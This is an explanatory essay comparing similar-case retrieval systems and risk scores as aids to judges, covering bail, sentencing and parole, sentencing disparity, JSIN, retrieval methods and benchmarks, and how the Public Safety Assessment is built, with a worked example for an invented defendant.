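# Similar-case retrieval and risk scoring as aids to judges

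## What judges decide and what the two designs show them

Similar-case retrieval and risk scoring are two kinds of software that inform judges in criminal cases. Similar-case retrieval finds past cases resembling the one before the judge and shows how courts decided them. A risk score is a number or category estimating the chance that a person will reoffend, face a new arrest or miss court. Both are decision aids, so the judge still makes the decision. Retrieval is most developed in China. Many countries use risk scores, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) noted in their review, *Man and Machine*, that most of the research on them comes from the United States.

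Supporters of either design tend to start from the same complaint, that what happens to a defendant depends too much on which judge hears the case. Whether software can help depends on what the judge is deciding, and the criminal process requires at least three quite different decisions.

### Bail, sentence and parole

After an arrest, the first decision is pretrial release, which settles whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. Bail strictly means money or property that the person forfeits by not coming back, but people often use the word for the whole decision. Under the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a federal judge starts from release on a promise to return. The judge may add conditions only if release on that promise alone would not reasonably assure the person's appearance or would endanger somebody,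 and must then choose the least restrictive conditions that are sufficient. Detention requires a finding that no conditions would be enough, and the facts behind a finding of danger must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence". For some serious charges, the presumption favors detention and the accused has to rebut it. The judge therefore mostly has to predict whether the person will come back and whether they will hurt anyone in the meantime.

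Some legislatures give judges less discretion. New York's legislature barred money bail and detention for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, and the Data Collaborative for Justice (2026), a research group, found that judges in New York City could legally set bail in only 34% of the cases arraigned in 2024. In China, a court, the police or the procuratorate (the state prosecution service) may each release a suspect on bail under the Criminal Procedure Law (National People's Congress, 2018), so the decision may not involve a judge. The procuratorate also approves arrests (China Justice Observer, 2018). Police and prosecutors would therefore be among the readers of a decision aid for Chinese bail.

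Sentencing usually leaves the judge more room. A legislature sets a minimum and a maximum, often far apart. The National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) sets three to ten years for an ordinary robbery, and anything from ten years to life or death for listed aggravated forms, such as robbing a bank. American federal judges get more guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes how the judge grades the offence from 1 to 43 and the defendant's record from I to VI, then uses the two grades to find a range of months in a table of 258 boxes. The judge next weighs a list of statutory factors and may choose a sentence outside the range, called a variance, as judges did in about 33% of sentences in 2024. (The U.S. Sentencing Commission recently eliminated an older way of leaving the range, the "departure".)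 The range was mandatory until 2005, when the Supreme Court held that a mandatory system violated the right to a jury trial because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The range is now advisory, but every federal sentence still starts from it, so these judges begin from a number even without software. They must also state their reasons in open court, under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

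Parole is release from prison, under supervision, before the sentence ends. In the United States, a parole board generally makes the decision. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, examined the 35 states where boards still have broad power to grant or refuse parole. The boards have between three and 21 members, whom the governor helps appoint in 34 states, and panels of two or three people often hear the case. In 24 states the test is roughly whether the applicant has a reasonable probability of obeying the law, which Wang considers so vague that a board can refuse almost anyone. Recent grant rates range from 4% in South Carolina to 76% in Wyoming. The comparison is rough because states count hearings differently, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Most of the boards consult a risk score at some point.

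Elsewhere, courts and parole boards make few or no parole decisions that these tools could inform. *Since you asked* (Wang, 2026) counts 17 states, plus Washington, D.C., that have ended or sharply curtailed discretionary parole. In England and Wales, most adults on standard sentences leave prison automatically at a set point, which a new law moved earlier for most of them from 1 October 2026, according to the Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* Chinese courts rule on parole, but the National People's Congress has barred it for recidivists, so many people with a second serious conviction cannot get it.

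### How far judges differ

Judicial discretion troubles people mainly because judges use it differently. Disparity means a difference in outcome between similar cases that neither the facts nor the law explains. The U.S. Code requires federal judges to consider the need to avoid "unwarranted sentence disparities" when sentencing, alongside the offence and the defendant's history.

Disparity between judges is hard to measure because a judge who looks harsh may have had more serious cases. TRAC, a nonprofit group that compiles federal court records, therefore compares judges within the same courthouse. Federal courthouses generally assign criminal cases at random, so over enough cases each judge should receive about the same mix. TRAC's *Prison Sentencing Patterns for Drug Offenses in U.S. District Courts* (2023) applied this method to drug sentences from July 2018 to June 2023 in 40 large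 courthouses. In San Diego, the most lenient judge's median sentence was 13 months and the harshest judge's was 77.5 months. In Tucson, the gap between the most lenient and harshest judges was only seven months. The median gap across the 40 courthouses was 36 months, and the median drug sentence across all these judges was 60 months.

Some of that gap is probably not disparity. The range between the two most extreme judges tends to widen as a bench gets bigger, and San Diego had 17 judges in the comparison. Some judges may have had as few as 30 drug sentences, so chance could have shifted their medians. The gap also varies over time, and was 12 months in San Diego when TRAC made a similar comparison in 2012. TRAC's earlier *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* adds that courthouses do not always assign cases randomly, since semi-retired judges may take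 on specialised work, and that a difference between judges does not by itself prove unwarranted disparity. Yet that study covered all offences at 159 courthouses, and in half of them the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. It is hard to attribute all of that to chance and unusual caseloads.

Averages can also hide disagreement, because a judge who is severe in one kind of case and generous in another may look ordinary overall. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) gives an example from outside criminal law, among the busiest asylum judges in New York City. Excluding a few outliers, these judges mostly showed a net difference from the court of about 3.8%, but a difference of about 18% on a measure of absolute disparity, which does not let differences in opposite directions cancel out.

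Bail decisions also vary with the judge. Oded Oren and a co-author, who described their study in Inquest, analysed nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments. Judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention than judges with no background in law enforcement or legal services, and they set cash bail roughly 32% higher, after controls for the charge and the defendant's record.

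### Desert and risk

When choosing a sentence, a judge has to consider both what the person deserves for the crime, which philosophers of punishment call desert, and what the person may do next. Federal law says a sentence should provide "just punishment" and protect the public from further crimes by the defendant. It also lists deterrence and treatment as aims. The statute does not rank these aims, and they can conflict. The standard example is youth. Many people think a 22-year-old is somewhat less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, because self-control is still developing at that age. But younger people also reoffend more often, so youth is a reason for a shorter sentence on grounds of desert and a longer one on grounds of risk.

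Similar cases bear mainly on what punishment an offender deserves. Past robbery sentences record what judges thought various robberies deserved, but they also reflect those judges' guesses about who was dangerous. Risk scores, in principle, bear only on what the person may do next. To turn a 50% chance of rearrest into a number of months, somebody has to decide how much prison a given risk can justify. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also separate the prediction from the decision, noting that a judge may accept a forecast in full and still give weight to retribution or deterrence.

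How well each design suits the task therefore depends on the decision. Before trial, the accused person is legally innocent and deserves no punishment, so the judge's decision rests almost entirely on the two forecasts. A risk score suits that decision well. Past bail decisions are less suitable because they mostly show what risks other judges were willing to take. Sentencing needs both kinds of information. Wang thinks parole boards should mainly consider the applicant's likely future conduct, because the sentencing judge has already dealt with the crime. But all 35 states require their boards to weigh the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history, or both.

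Past cases also have a legal standing that risk scores lack, and it differs between legal traditions. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a higher court's ruling on a point of law is precedent, which binds the courts below it in later cases. In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, the code is the main source of law and past judgments are persuasive but not formally binding, although lower courts seldom ignore a settled line of decisions from the top court. China is closer to the civil-law model, but its Supreme People's Court also selects "guiding cases" for other courts to consult. In both traditions, the length of one robber's sentence does not normally bind the judge who sentences the next, so a list of similar cases is mostly information about courts' practice, even in common-law systems.

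### One defendant, two screens

An invented defendant, Ellis, helps show the difference. He is 22. He walked into a convenience store, showed the clerk a knife and left with $340. Nobody was injured, and he later pleaded guilty. He has one earlier robbery conviction, for taking a phone from a student by force when he was 19. He missed one court date in that case and served fourteen months. He has no steady job. His state, also invented, allows a sentence of two to fifteen years. For comparison, federal courts sentenced 1,249 people for robbery in fiscal year 2025, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *District at a Glance* puts their median sentence at 90 months, though most American robbery cases go to state courts.

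Suppose first that the court uses similar-case retrieval. The top of the screen lists the features the system matched on: robbery, knife shown, no injury, one earlier robbery, guilty plea, aged 18 to 25. Below them, the screen shows five judgments from the case pool, the set of past cases the system can draw on. Each has a court, a year, a short summary and a sentence. The five sentences are 36, 42, 48, 60 and 84 months. The judge can open any of the judgments and read the reasons. In the 84-month case, the robber kept the clerk in a back room for twenty minutes. In the 36-month case, the robber brought the money back the next morning. The judge can then ask which of these people Ellis most resembles, and so can his lawyer if the court shares the list. The screen does not show what any of the five did after leaving prison.

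With a risk score the screen is shorter. It shows Ellis's name, the figure 8 out of 10, the word "high", and a note that 55% of past defendants with this score were arrested again within two years. Underneath are the inputs: his age, his two convictions, the missed court date and his lack of a job. Real tools use similar inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list age, criminal history, pending charges and employment as typical, and race is not among them. The knife appears, if at all, as a tick beside "violent offence", and the twenty minutes in the back room would not appear here either. The screen shows no sentence lengths, so the judge has to get from 55% to a sentence unaided.

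Some pretrial tools also recommend a decision. New York City's tool bases its recommendation on an estimate of how likely a person is to return to court. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, the recommendation was release without conditions in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023.

Either design may show judges a number before they have settled on their own. This raises the problem of anchoring, the tendency of numerical judgments to shift toward a number seen beforehand. However, the numbers in the two designs come from quite different records.

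| Design | What the judge sees | Past data behind it | What it claims to tell the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-case retrieval | A handful of past cases, with facts, reasons and outcomes | Earlier judgments: what courts decided | How courts have usually treated conduct like this |
| Risk score | A number or category, sometimes with a recommendation | Records of people at liberty: who reoffended, had a new arrest or missed court | How likely this person is to do the same |

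## How similar-case retrieval works and the case for it

The five judgments on the judge's screen in Ellis's case came from a much larger collection, the case pool, which somebody had to assemble. The software described Ellis's case in a form it could search with, scored past cases for their similarity to it, ranked them and displayed the top five. The rule for scoring similarity is called the similarity measure. It matters more than the rest of the design because any two robberies are alike in some ways and different in others, and the measure determines which of those ways count.

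### The pool and the query

Building a pool mostly means cleaning up documents that courts wrote for other purposes. *LeCaRDv2* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes the process for a collection that researchers use to test Chinese retrieval systems. The team started with more than 4.3 million criminal judgments from the Chinese courts' public website. Software split each judgment into the facts, the court's reasons and the decision, and extracted the charges and the articles of the criminal law that the court cited. The team removed judgments whose facts had fewer than 50 characters, along with those from the simplified procedure that Chinese courts use for minor crimes with clear facts. The finished pool holds 55,192 cases.

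Choices like these limit what a search can find. Cases from the simplified procedure probably include many of the lightest sentences, so leaving them out may make ordinary punishment look heavier than it is. A search also misses judgments that courts never publish. American federal courts avoid some of these gaps by reporting to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose staff enter the details in a database. According to the Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the courts send it about 315,000 documents a year, and in 2025 these covered more than 66,000 original sentencings.

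The system compares a description of the present case, called the query, with every case in the pool. Some systems ask the user to choose from menus, while others take a passage of text, usually an account of the facts. The LeCaRDv2 queries are the fact sections of finished judgments, which makes the test a little unrealistic because the court already knew its decision when it wrote them, and probably used words that fit the charge. A judge who searches before deciding has to work from an indictment and a case file.

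### Matching on legal categories

The simplest similarity measure is a fixed list of legal categories. Two cases match only if they fall into the same ones. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* (JSIN) works this way. The Commission released this online tool in 2021 for federal judges, but anyone can use it.

A user picks the primary guideline, which is roughly the type of offence, such as robbery or tax evasion, and the defendant's two grades in the federal sentencing table, the offence level and the criminal history category. In drug trafficking cases, the user also picks the main drug. JSIN then finds everyone sentenced in federal court in the last five full fiscal years who matches on all of these. It shows how their sentences compared with the guideline range, what share of them went to prison, and the average and median length of their prison terms. These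 are comparable-case statistics, meaning averages, medians or ranges from matching past cases, shown without the cases themselves, so a judge cannot open a case and read why the sentence was low. If fewer than three matching people went to prison, JSIN gives no sentencing figures.

Exact matching lets everybody see why a past case counted, but it is crude. A person at offence level 20 does not match one at level 21, however similar their crimes, while two people can reach the same level for different reasons, one because of a weapon and the other because of the sum stolen. The categories also sometimes miss something large. Federal law adds at least five years for carrying a gun during a violent crime, served after any other sentence, and the offence level does not reflect those years. The Commission therefore built a filter that separates people with such a conviction from those without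 one. Any system of fixed categories will need additions of this kind, because nobody can add a missing feature until someone notices that it matters.

Defence lawyers have objected mainly to whom JSIN counts. *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, an article the law firm Carlton Fields published soon after the launch, argues that the tool's omissions push the reported sentences upward. By default, JSIN averages only the sentences of people who went to prison. If six of the ten defendants in one box of the table got 24 months in prison and the other four got probation, which is supervision in the community instead of prison, the default average is 24 months. Counting each probation sentence as zero lowers the average to 14.4 months.

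The median doesn't change in this example because, with the ten sentences in order, the middle two are both 24 months. It would change only if at least half the group got probation. Real sentences are more spread out, so their medians do shift. Carlton Fields found that JSIN gave a median of 18 months for tax evasion at offence level 17 with little or no criminal record, and that counting probation lowered it to 12.

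The figure a judge should see depends on what the judge is deciding. For a judge who has already chosen prison and wants to know how long, the 24-month average is the useful figure. For a judge still choosing between prison and probation, that average leaves out the four in ten defendants who received probation, and the 14.4-month average is a sentence no defendant received. That judge would do best to see that four defendants received probation and six received 24 months. JSIN does display the share who avoided prison, but a judge in a hurry may well remember only the average.

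The U.S. Sentencing Commission has since added an optional filter that includes sentences without prison. The filter counts probation as zero months and includes time in alternatives to prison, such as home confinement. The Commission suggests using it for boxes where many people avoided prison. It has kept the prison-only average as the default because, it says, most federal sentences consist of prison alone.

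The lawyers also object to how JSIN handles cooperators and mandatory sentences. It leaves out people who got a lower sentence for helping prosecutors. That is reasonable for most comparisons, but Carlton Fields points to defendants who pleaded guilty and wanted to help but knew nothing useful, and who may closely resemble the cooperators. JSIN also includes mandatory minimum sentences, where the judge had no choice. This objection seems harder to answer, because if the tool exists to show judges how their colleagues use discretion, sentences that Congress fixed do not belong in the average.

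The article's remedy is to show the judge the whole distribution. In the tax example, 75% of the sentences fell below the guideline range, and the most common sentence was probation, at almost 23%. The guideline range for that box is 24 to 30 months, so even JSIN's higher median of 18 months is below the range where the judge starts. The tool therefore encourages harsher sentences than the full record would, but it is doubtful that it encourages harsher sentences than the guidelines alone would. The Commission tells judges to consult JSIN only after they have calculated the range, and denies that the averages are recommendations. People opened the tool nearly 5,000 times a month in 2025. The Commission counts more than 16,000 users but does not separate judges from lawyers and probation officers.

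### Matching words

Most of the world's judgments do not come sorted into boxes, and word matching needs only their text. The standard method, BM25, dates from the 1990s and still serves as the yardstick for newer systems. It gives each past judgment d a score for the query q:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) ]

IDF(t) = ln [ 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) ]

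The sum runs over the words t in the query. IDF(t) is the weight of word t, which is high for rare words. N is the number of judgments in the pool, and n(t) is the number that contain t. f(t, d) is how often t occurs in judgment d, |d| is the judgment's length, and L is the average length in the pool. The settings k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter, respectively. Common values are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

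Suppose the pool has 1,000 judgments averaging 500 words, and the query is "knife" and "clerk". "Knife" appears in 100 of the judgments and "clerk" in 20, which gives them weights of 2.30 and 3.89. Judgment A is 500 words long and contains each word once. For a single mention in a judgment of average length, the rest of the formula comes to 1, so A scores 2.30 + 3.89 = 6.19. Judgment B is the same length but uses "knife" six times and "clerk" not at all. Six mentions multiply the weight by 6 × 2.2 / (6 + 1.2), or 1.83, so B scores 4.21 and ranks second. Further repetition soon adds little, because with these settings the multiplier for a judgment of average length can never reach 2.2. Longer judgments also score lower for the same number of mentions, so A would score 4.39 if it were 1,000 words long.

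Suppose that in case A a clerk noticed a knife in a shoplifter's bag, while in case B a robber held a knife to a cashier. For Ellis, B is the closer case, but it ranks second because the court wrote "cashier" rather than "clerk".

The same preference for rare features also works for statutes. Li and colleagues scored two judgments by adding up a weight for every article of the criminal law that both cite. Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the number of cases in the pool and the number that cite the article. In a pool of 1,000 cases, an article cited by 500 adds 0.7 to the score (using natural logarithms), and one cited by only ten adds 4.6. Comparing articles avoids the problem of synonyms. However, a new case has no judgment yet, so the judge or prosecutor has to supply the articles, and if they have the wrong crime in mind, they will get the wrong cases.

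### Comparing whole texts

One way around the cashier problem is to use an encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. The encoder turns each judgment into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

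An encoder has to learn which similarities matter in law. *Cassette* (2026), one of the newest systems, trains on sets that each contain a query, one case labelled relevant and several that are not. Training moves the relevant case closer to the query and the others further away. Some of the others are deliberately difficult cases with high BM25 scores, so the network has to learn from something other than shared words.

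The system can compute vectors for the whole pool in advance, so each query needs only one new vector. An earlier system, CaseLink, linked cases to their neighbours and their charges in a network and used these links in computing each case's vector, which improved accuracy. But it had to rebuild the network for every new query, which took 3,572 seconds, almost an hour, on the LeCaRDv2 pool. *Cassette* trains a lighter model to imitate CaseLink's rankings. This model returns results in about a hundredth of a second and performs at least as well on LeCaRDv2.

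Long cases are still a problem because some models process only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average LeCaRDv2 case has 4,766 and the longest has more than 222,000. Comparing vectors also produces a score without reasons. A lawyer using JSIN can say exactly why a case matched, but the only way to check a cosine similarity of 0.83 is to read the case and see whether it seems similar.

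Many recent systems therefore combine measures to rank past cases. *GLIER* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read a statement of facts and write the likely charge, followed by the legal elements that support it. For a fight in a restaurant, it should produce the charge of affray and elements such as "armed brawl" and "multiple participants". A small network then ranks past cases using five numbers: the model's confidence in the charge, its confidence in the elements, whether the charge matches, the share of elements that match, and the BM25 score.

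The team tested the parts separately on LeCaRDv2, using mean average precision, which is 100 when every relevant case ranks above every irrelevant one. BM25 alone scored 58.4, charges and elements alone 50.2, and all the parts together 76.6. Removing the charge lowered the combined score to 60.2, while removing the elements lowered it by only about three points. Legal categories do badly on their own because they produce ties. Every theft matches every other theft, so the wording is needed to tell them apart.

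The system then displays the ranked cases, and most judges will read only the top of the list. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which law students who saw harsher past cases tended to choose harsher sentences, so the choice of which few cases to show can influence the sentence.

### How well retrieval works

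To test a retrieval system, researchers need people to judge which past cases are similar. The main Chinese tests are the two LeCaRD datasets. The first has 107 queries with 100 candidate cases each. LeCaRDv2 has 800 queries: 600 ordinary cases spread evenly over the 50 most frequent charges, 100 from appeals and retrials, and 100 with disputes about procedure. For each LeCaRDv2 query, Li and colleagues used several search methods to narrow the pool to 30 cases, which criminal-law experts then graded. The experts judged separately whether the crime was legally the same, whether the circumstances relevant to sentencing were similar, and whether the procedural disputes were similar. They then gave an overall grade at their own discretion.

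Three of the 41 experts graded each case, after several hours of training. Their agreement on the overall grade had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team takes this as a sign of high quality, but the usual label is "moderate". If trained specialists using the same written criteria agree only moderately about which cases are alike, no software can satisfy all of them.

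A very simple rule does almost as well on these tests as the high-scoring systems, as Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) show in *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*. Their rule puts every case with the same main charge as the query first and uses BM25 to break ties. The comparison uses NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant cases appear near the top of the first ten results. It also covers CAIL2022, a smaller Chinese test with 40 queries.

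| Test | BM25 | Best trained system | Same charge first, then BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 | 0.742 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| First LeCaRD | 0.682 | 0.845 | 0.820 |
| CAIL2022 | 0.764 | 0.851 | 0.831 |

Among trained systems, KELLER did best on both LeCaRD tests and Qwen3-8B-Reranker did best on CAIL2022. KELLER, from 2024, uses a language model to break each case into crimes and the facts behind them. Qwen3-8B-Reranker, from 2025, is a general text-ranking model.

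The simple rule works so well on LeCaRDv2 largely because the experts gave the top grades to cases in which the legal elements of the crime matched, and those elements nearly determine the charge. About 97% of the candidates with the same charge as the query count as relevant. When Liu and colleagues compared only cases with the same charge, KELLER's lead over BM25 shrank from 0.103 to 0.026. A sentencing judge already knows the charge and needs help distinguishing between cases that share it, such as the robbery with twenty minutes in the back room and the robbery where the money was returned. A system can score very well on LeCaRDv2 without making such distinctions well.

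Relying on the charge can also rank useful cases too low. In the first LeCaRD, 42% of the relevant cases carry a different charge from the query. This can happen when a theft turns into a robbery because the thief fights to get away. KELLER placed 66% of the relevant cases with the same charge in its top ten, but only 26% of those with a different charge. BM25, which does not take charges into account, found about 37% of each.

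Searching the whole pool is much harder than ranking a shortlist. *Cassette* ran all 160 LeCaRDv2 test queries against all 55,192 cases. Each query has about 24 relevant cases, and the top 30 results from BM25 contained 23.6% of them. The best result, from *Cassette* re-ranking a BM25 shortlist, was 26.5%, or between six and seven cases. The true figures are probably better, because the experts graded only 30 cases per query and the test treats every ungraded case as irrelevant. The newer systems help more with the order of the list. On a scale where a system scores 100 if the first result is always relevant and 50 if the first relevant result is always second, BM25 scored 31 and *Cassette* 67. A judge who reads five cases gains more from this better ordering than from one more relevant case somewhere in the top 30.

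Results from different papers can seldom be compared directly. *JUREX-4E* (2025) notes that some researchers test on a subset of 1,390 LeCaRDv2 cases and others on the full pool. The setup matters enough that BM25 has a mean average precision of 58.4 in the GLIER paper and 33.7 in the *Cassette* paper. Small test sets also mislead. On the first LeCaRD, GLIER put at least one relevant case in its top three for 95.5% of queries, against 83.8% for KELLER. But that test set has only about 22 queries, so GLIER failed on just one, and KELLER still had the higher mean average precision.

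Canadian tests instead count a case as relevant if the judge cited it. In the 2022 COLIEE competition, the first five results from *Cassette* contained 44% of the cited cases, against 21% for BM25. In the 2023 edition, its best figure was 41%, against 31% for BM25. Citation is a more practical test of usefulness than an expert's grade, although judges can cite only the cases they know about. These cases also come from Canada's Federal Court, which does not handle sentencing for robbery.

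### The argument from like cases

The first argument for showing judges past cases is equality. People who did the same thing in the same circumstances should receive the same punishment, and a judge cannot ensure that without knowing what the others received. Most judges know their own sentences well but know their colleagues' mainly by hearsay. On this view, much of the disparity in sentencing arises because judges do not know how similar cases were sentenced, and showing them those cases would reduce it.

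China's Supreme People's Court adopted similar-case retrieval for roughly these reasons. China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System?* (2020) summarises an article by two of the court's judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian. They wrote that the public complained of "different judgments for the same case", which they blamed on vague statutes, judges' different readings of the law and weak checks on discretion. They also gave a reason specific to China, where senior officials in each court used to review draft judgments directly. This interfered with judges' independence, and reforms since 2014 have restricted it, but the court then worried that judges had no supervision at all. Comparison with similar cases, which judges must now search for in some kinds of case, was meant to fill the gap.

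American advocates want the same tool for nearly the opposite reason, because it leaves judges their discretion. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, compares retrieval with two alternatives. The federal guidelines, while they were mandatory, reduced judges to looking up an answer in a table. Risk scores, he argues, steer judges toward keeping dangerous people locked up, at the expense of the other aims of punishment. Retrieval does neither. The computer sorts and records past sentences, which computers do well, and the judge compares the facts, as judges already do every day. He illustrates this with a Scottish example that resembles Ellis's case, in which a young man robs a shop with a knife and hurts nobody. The judge can search for similar crimes or for similar defendants, and so has a say in what "similar" means.

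The Chinese and American arguments conflict. The list can reduce disparity only by changing sentences, which limits discretion in practice. The two arguments are most compatible if many outlying sentences are accidental. A judge who gives 84 months without realising that colleagues give about 48 may reconsider on learning this, while one who has a good reason for 84 can keep to it and explain why. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many outliers are accidental, which is an empirical question.

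Advocates also value the reasons that come with a past judgment. Ellis's judge can set the 84-month case aside once they know about the back room. When each sentence in the range from 36 to 84 months comes with an explanation, the judge can see how other judges have disagreed and decide which side to take. This is a strong argument for case lists, but not for systems that show only statistics, such as JSIN, which gives a median without any reasons to examine.

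Their last argument is that retrieval does not predict what anyone will do. The judge compares only past events that a court has found to be true. The fact that other young men without jobs went on to commit crimes does not lengthen Ellis's sentence. Many people find that much easier to accept than punishment for a statistical risk. But past sentences reflect earlier judges' own guesses about danger, so retrieval does not avoid prediction entirely.

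Donohue concedes that past sentences describe what judges did without justifying it, so a system that follows them tends to repeat past practice. He also concedes that such a system might increase disparity, because a judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases and trial judges' findings of fact are hard to overturn. The equality argument also assumes that people can tell which cases are alike. They probably can, well enough, for an ordinary knife robbery, but the LeCaRDv2 experts' moderate agreement suggests that for many other cases the answer will depend on who designed the similarity measure.

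### Earlier sentencing information systems

Courts tried similar-case retrieval long before neural networks, using what were called sentencing information systems. In the 1980s the Canadian criminologist Anthony Doob and his colleague Norman Park built one of the first. Judges could enter the main features of a case and see how courts had sentenced similar ones. Courts in several provinces tried it, but few judges used it much and the project ended. According to Doob, most judges had little interest in their colleagues' sentences, partly because the appeal courts did not give sentencing figures much weight.

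Scotland's designers worked harder to win over judges. Researchers at Strathclyde University built a prototype for the High Court of Justiciary, which hears the country's most serious criminal cases, and thought its success would depend heavily on how judges received it. In October 1996 The Lawyer's *Scots judges back sentencing system* reported that, according to the university's feasibility study, High Court judges had welcomed the idea. The court used the system, but it lapsed in the 2000s, after the researchers had handed it over to the court service. Besides judges' support, a system of this kind needs new cases every month.

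The Judicial Commission of New South Wales, in Australia, which also trains judges, has kept its system going for more than thirty years. Donohue cites the system for its summary statistics and for organising data around different reasons for punishment. It has probably lasted partly because judges find the statistics in the same place as the legislation, judgments and handbooks they need for other work, and do not have to type in the data.

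Adoption was limited in the United States, Donohue writes, because much of the work of entering data fell on sentencing judges and their staff, and because critics thought the resulting records unrepresentative. He suggested in 2019 that software could read transcripts and court documents instead. Language models can now do much of this. Two law graduate students checked 100 of the case summaries that a language model had written for GLIER and found that 97% of the charges and 82% of the legal elements were correct. That is accurate enough for a search index, but with nearly one in five legal elements wrong, a judge would be unwise to rely on a summary without reading the case.

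Better data entry would not have saved the Canadian system, because its judges were not interested. Scott (2013), in *The Skeptic's Guide to Information Sharing at Sentencing*, thinks this is the basic weakness of the whole approach. Sharing information about past sentences has broad support among scholars and judges, but he argues that it rests on a "heroic assumption" that judges will follow their colleagues' practice once they know it. They can just as easily ignore the information or move further from that practice. He still sees a use for it as a supplement to sentencing guidelines, provided that prosecutors and defence lawyers see the same information as the judge. JSIN, which came eight years later and has since had a randomized pilot, meets both conditions. Its categories come from the guidelines, and lawyers can query it themselves, as did the one who objected to its 18-month median.

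## How risk scoring works and the case for it

A risk score is based on what people did after their release, rather than on past judgments, which retrieval uses. Its developers collect many cases in which a court released someone, record who missed court or had a new arrest, and look for earlier facts that could have predicted those outcomes. They then convert those facts into a few points that a computer can add up.

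American bail courts use such scores widely. Close to two-thirds of jurisdictions in a 2019 survey had a pretrial tool, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). That group supports courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool now found in dozens of American jurisdictions. The PSA is a good example to work through because its whole formula is public.

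### Building a score

The makers of a risk score have to choose an outcome to predict. *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, defines the PSA's three outcomes as missing court, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for a violent offence. A missed hearing counts only if the court issues a warrant or something similar in response, so the same absence may count in one courthouse and not in another. A new arrest counts even if it was only a citation and no conviction followed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust missed court dates more than arrests, because many crimes never reach the police and arrests depend partly on how much policing an area gets.

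The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which created the PSA, reports in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that researchers working with it searched 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions for the facts that best predicted the three outcomes. (A later local study, UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, puts the number of cases behind the tool at about 750,000.) The researchers settled on nine factors, which cover the person's age, current charge and criminal record. The factors do not include race, ethnicity, geography or employment.

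To decide how much each factor should count, statisticians usually fit a logistic regression:

ln [ p / (1 − p) ] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, and each x is 1 if the person has that factor and 0 if not. The computer chooses the weights b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The odds are p / (1 − p). Each factor a person has multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, e raised to the power b, which statisticians call the odds ratio.

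Suppose that people with none of the factors have a 10% chance of a new arrest, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a pending charge has an odds ratio of 3 and being 22 or younger an odds ratio of 2. A pending charge alone raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Youth alone raises them to 2 to 9, or 18%. With both, the odds are 6 to 9, or 40%.

The last step is rounding. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA's makers appear to have rounded each odds ratio to the nearest whole number and used the result as points. This loses some information. In the example, the two factors together multiply the odds by 6, but their points, 3 and 2, add up to 5. People usually stay in the same order, however, which is most of what a score provides. *Psychological AI* defends rounding as a way to improve prediction, and describes a method called "select-regress-and-round" that deliberately gives up precision.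 This is plausible, since a weight fitted to three decimal places partly reflects chance patterns in the data that will not recur in later cases.

### Scoring Ellis

The PSA is a bail tool, so this example uses Ellis's situation on the day after his arrest, before he pleaded guilty. Suppose he missed a court date two and a half years ago and has no other charge pending. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means that the factor does not count toward that outcome.

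| Factor | Ellis | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Other charge pending at arrest | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
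| Any earlier conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | One | – | 1 | 1 |
| Missed court in the past two years | No | 0 | 0 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | 2 of 7 | 6 of 13 | 4 of 7 |
| **Result** | | 3 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | Violence flag |

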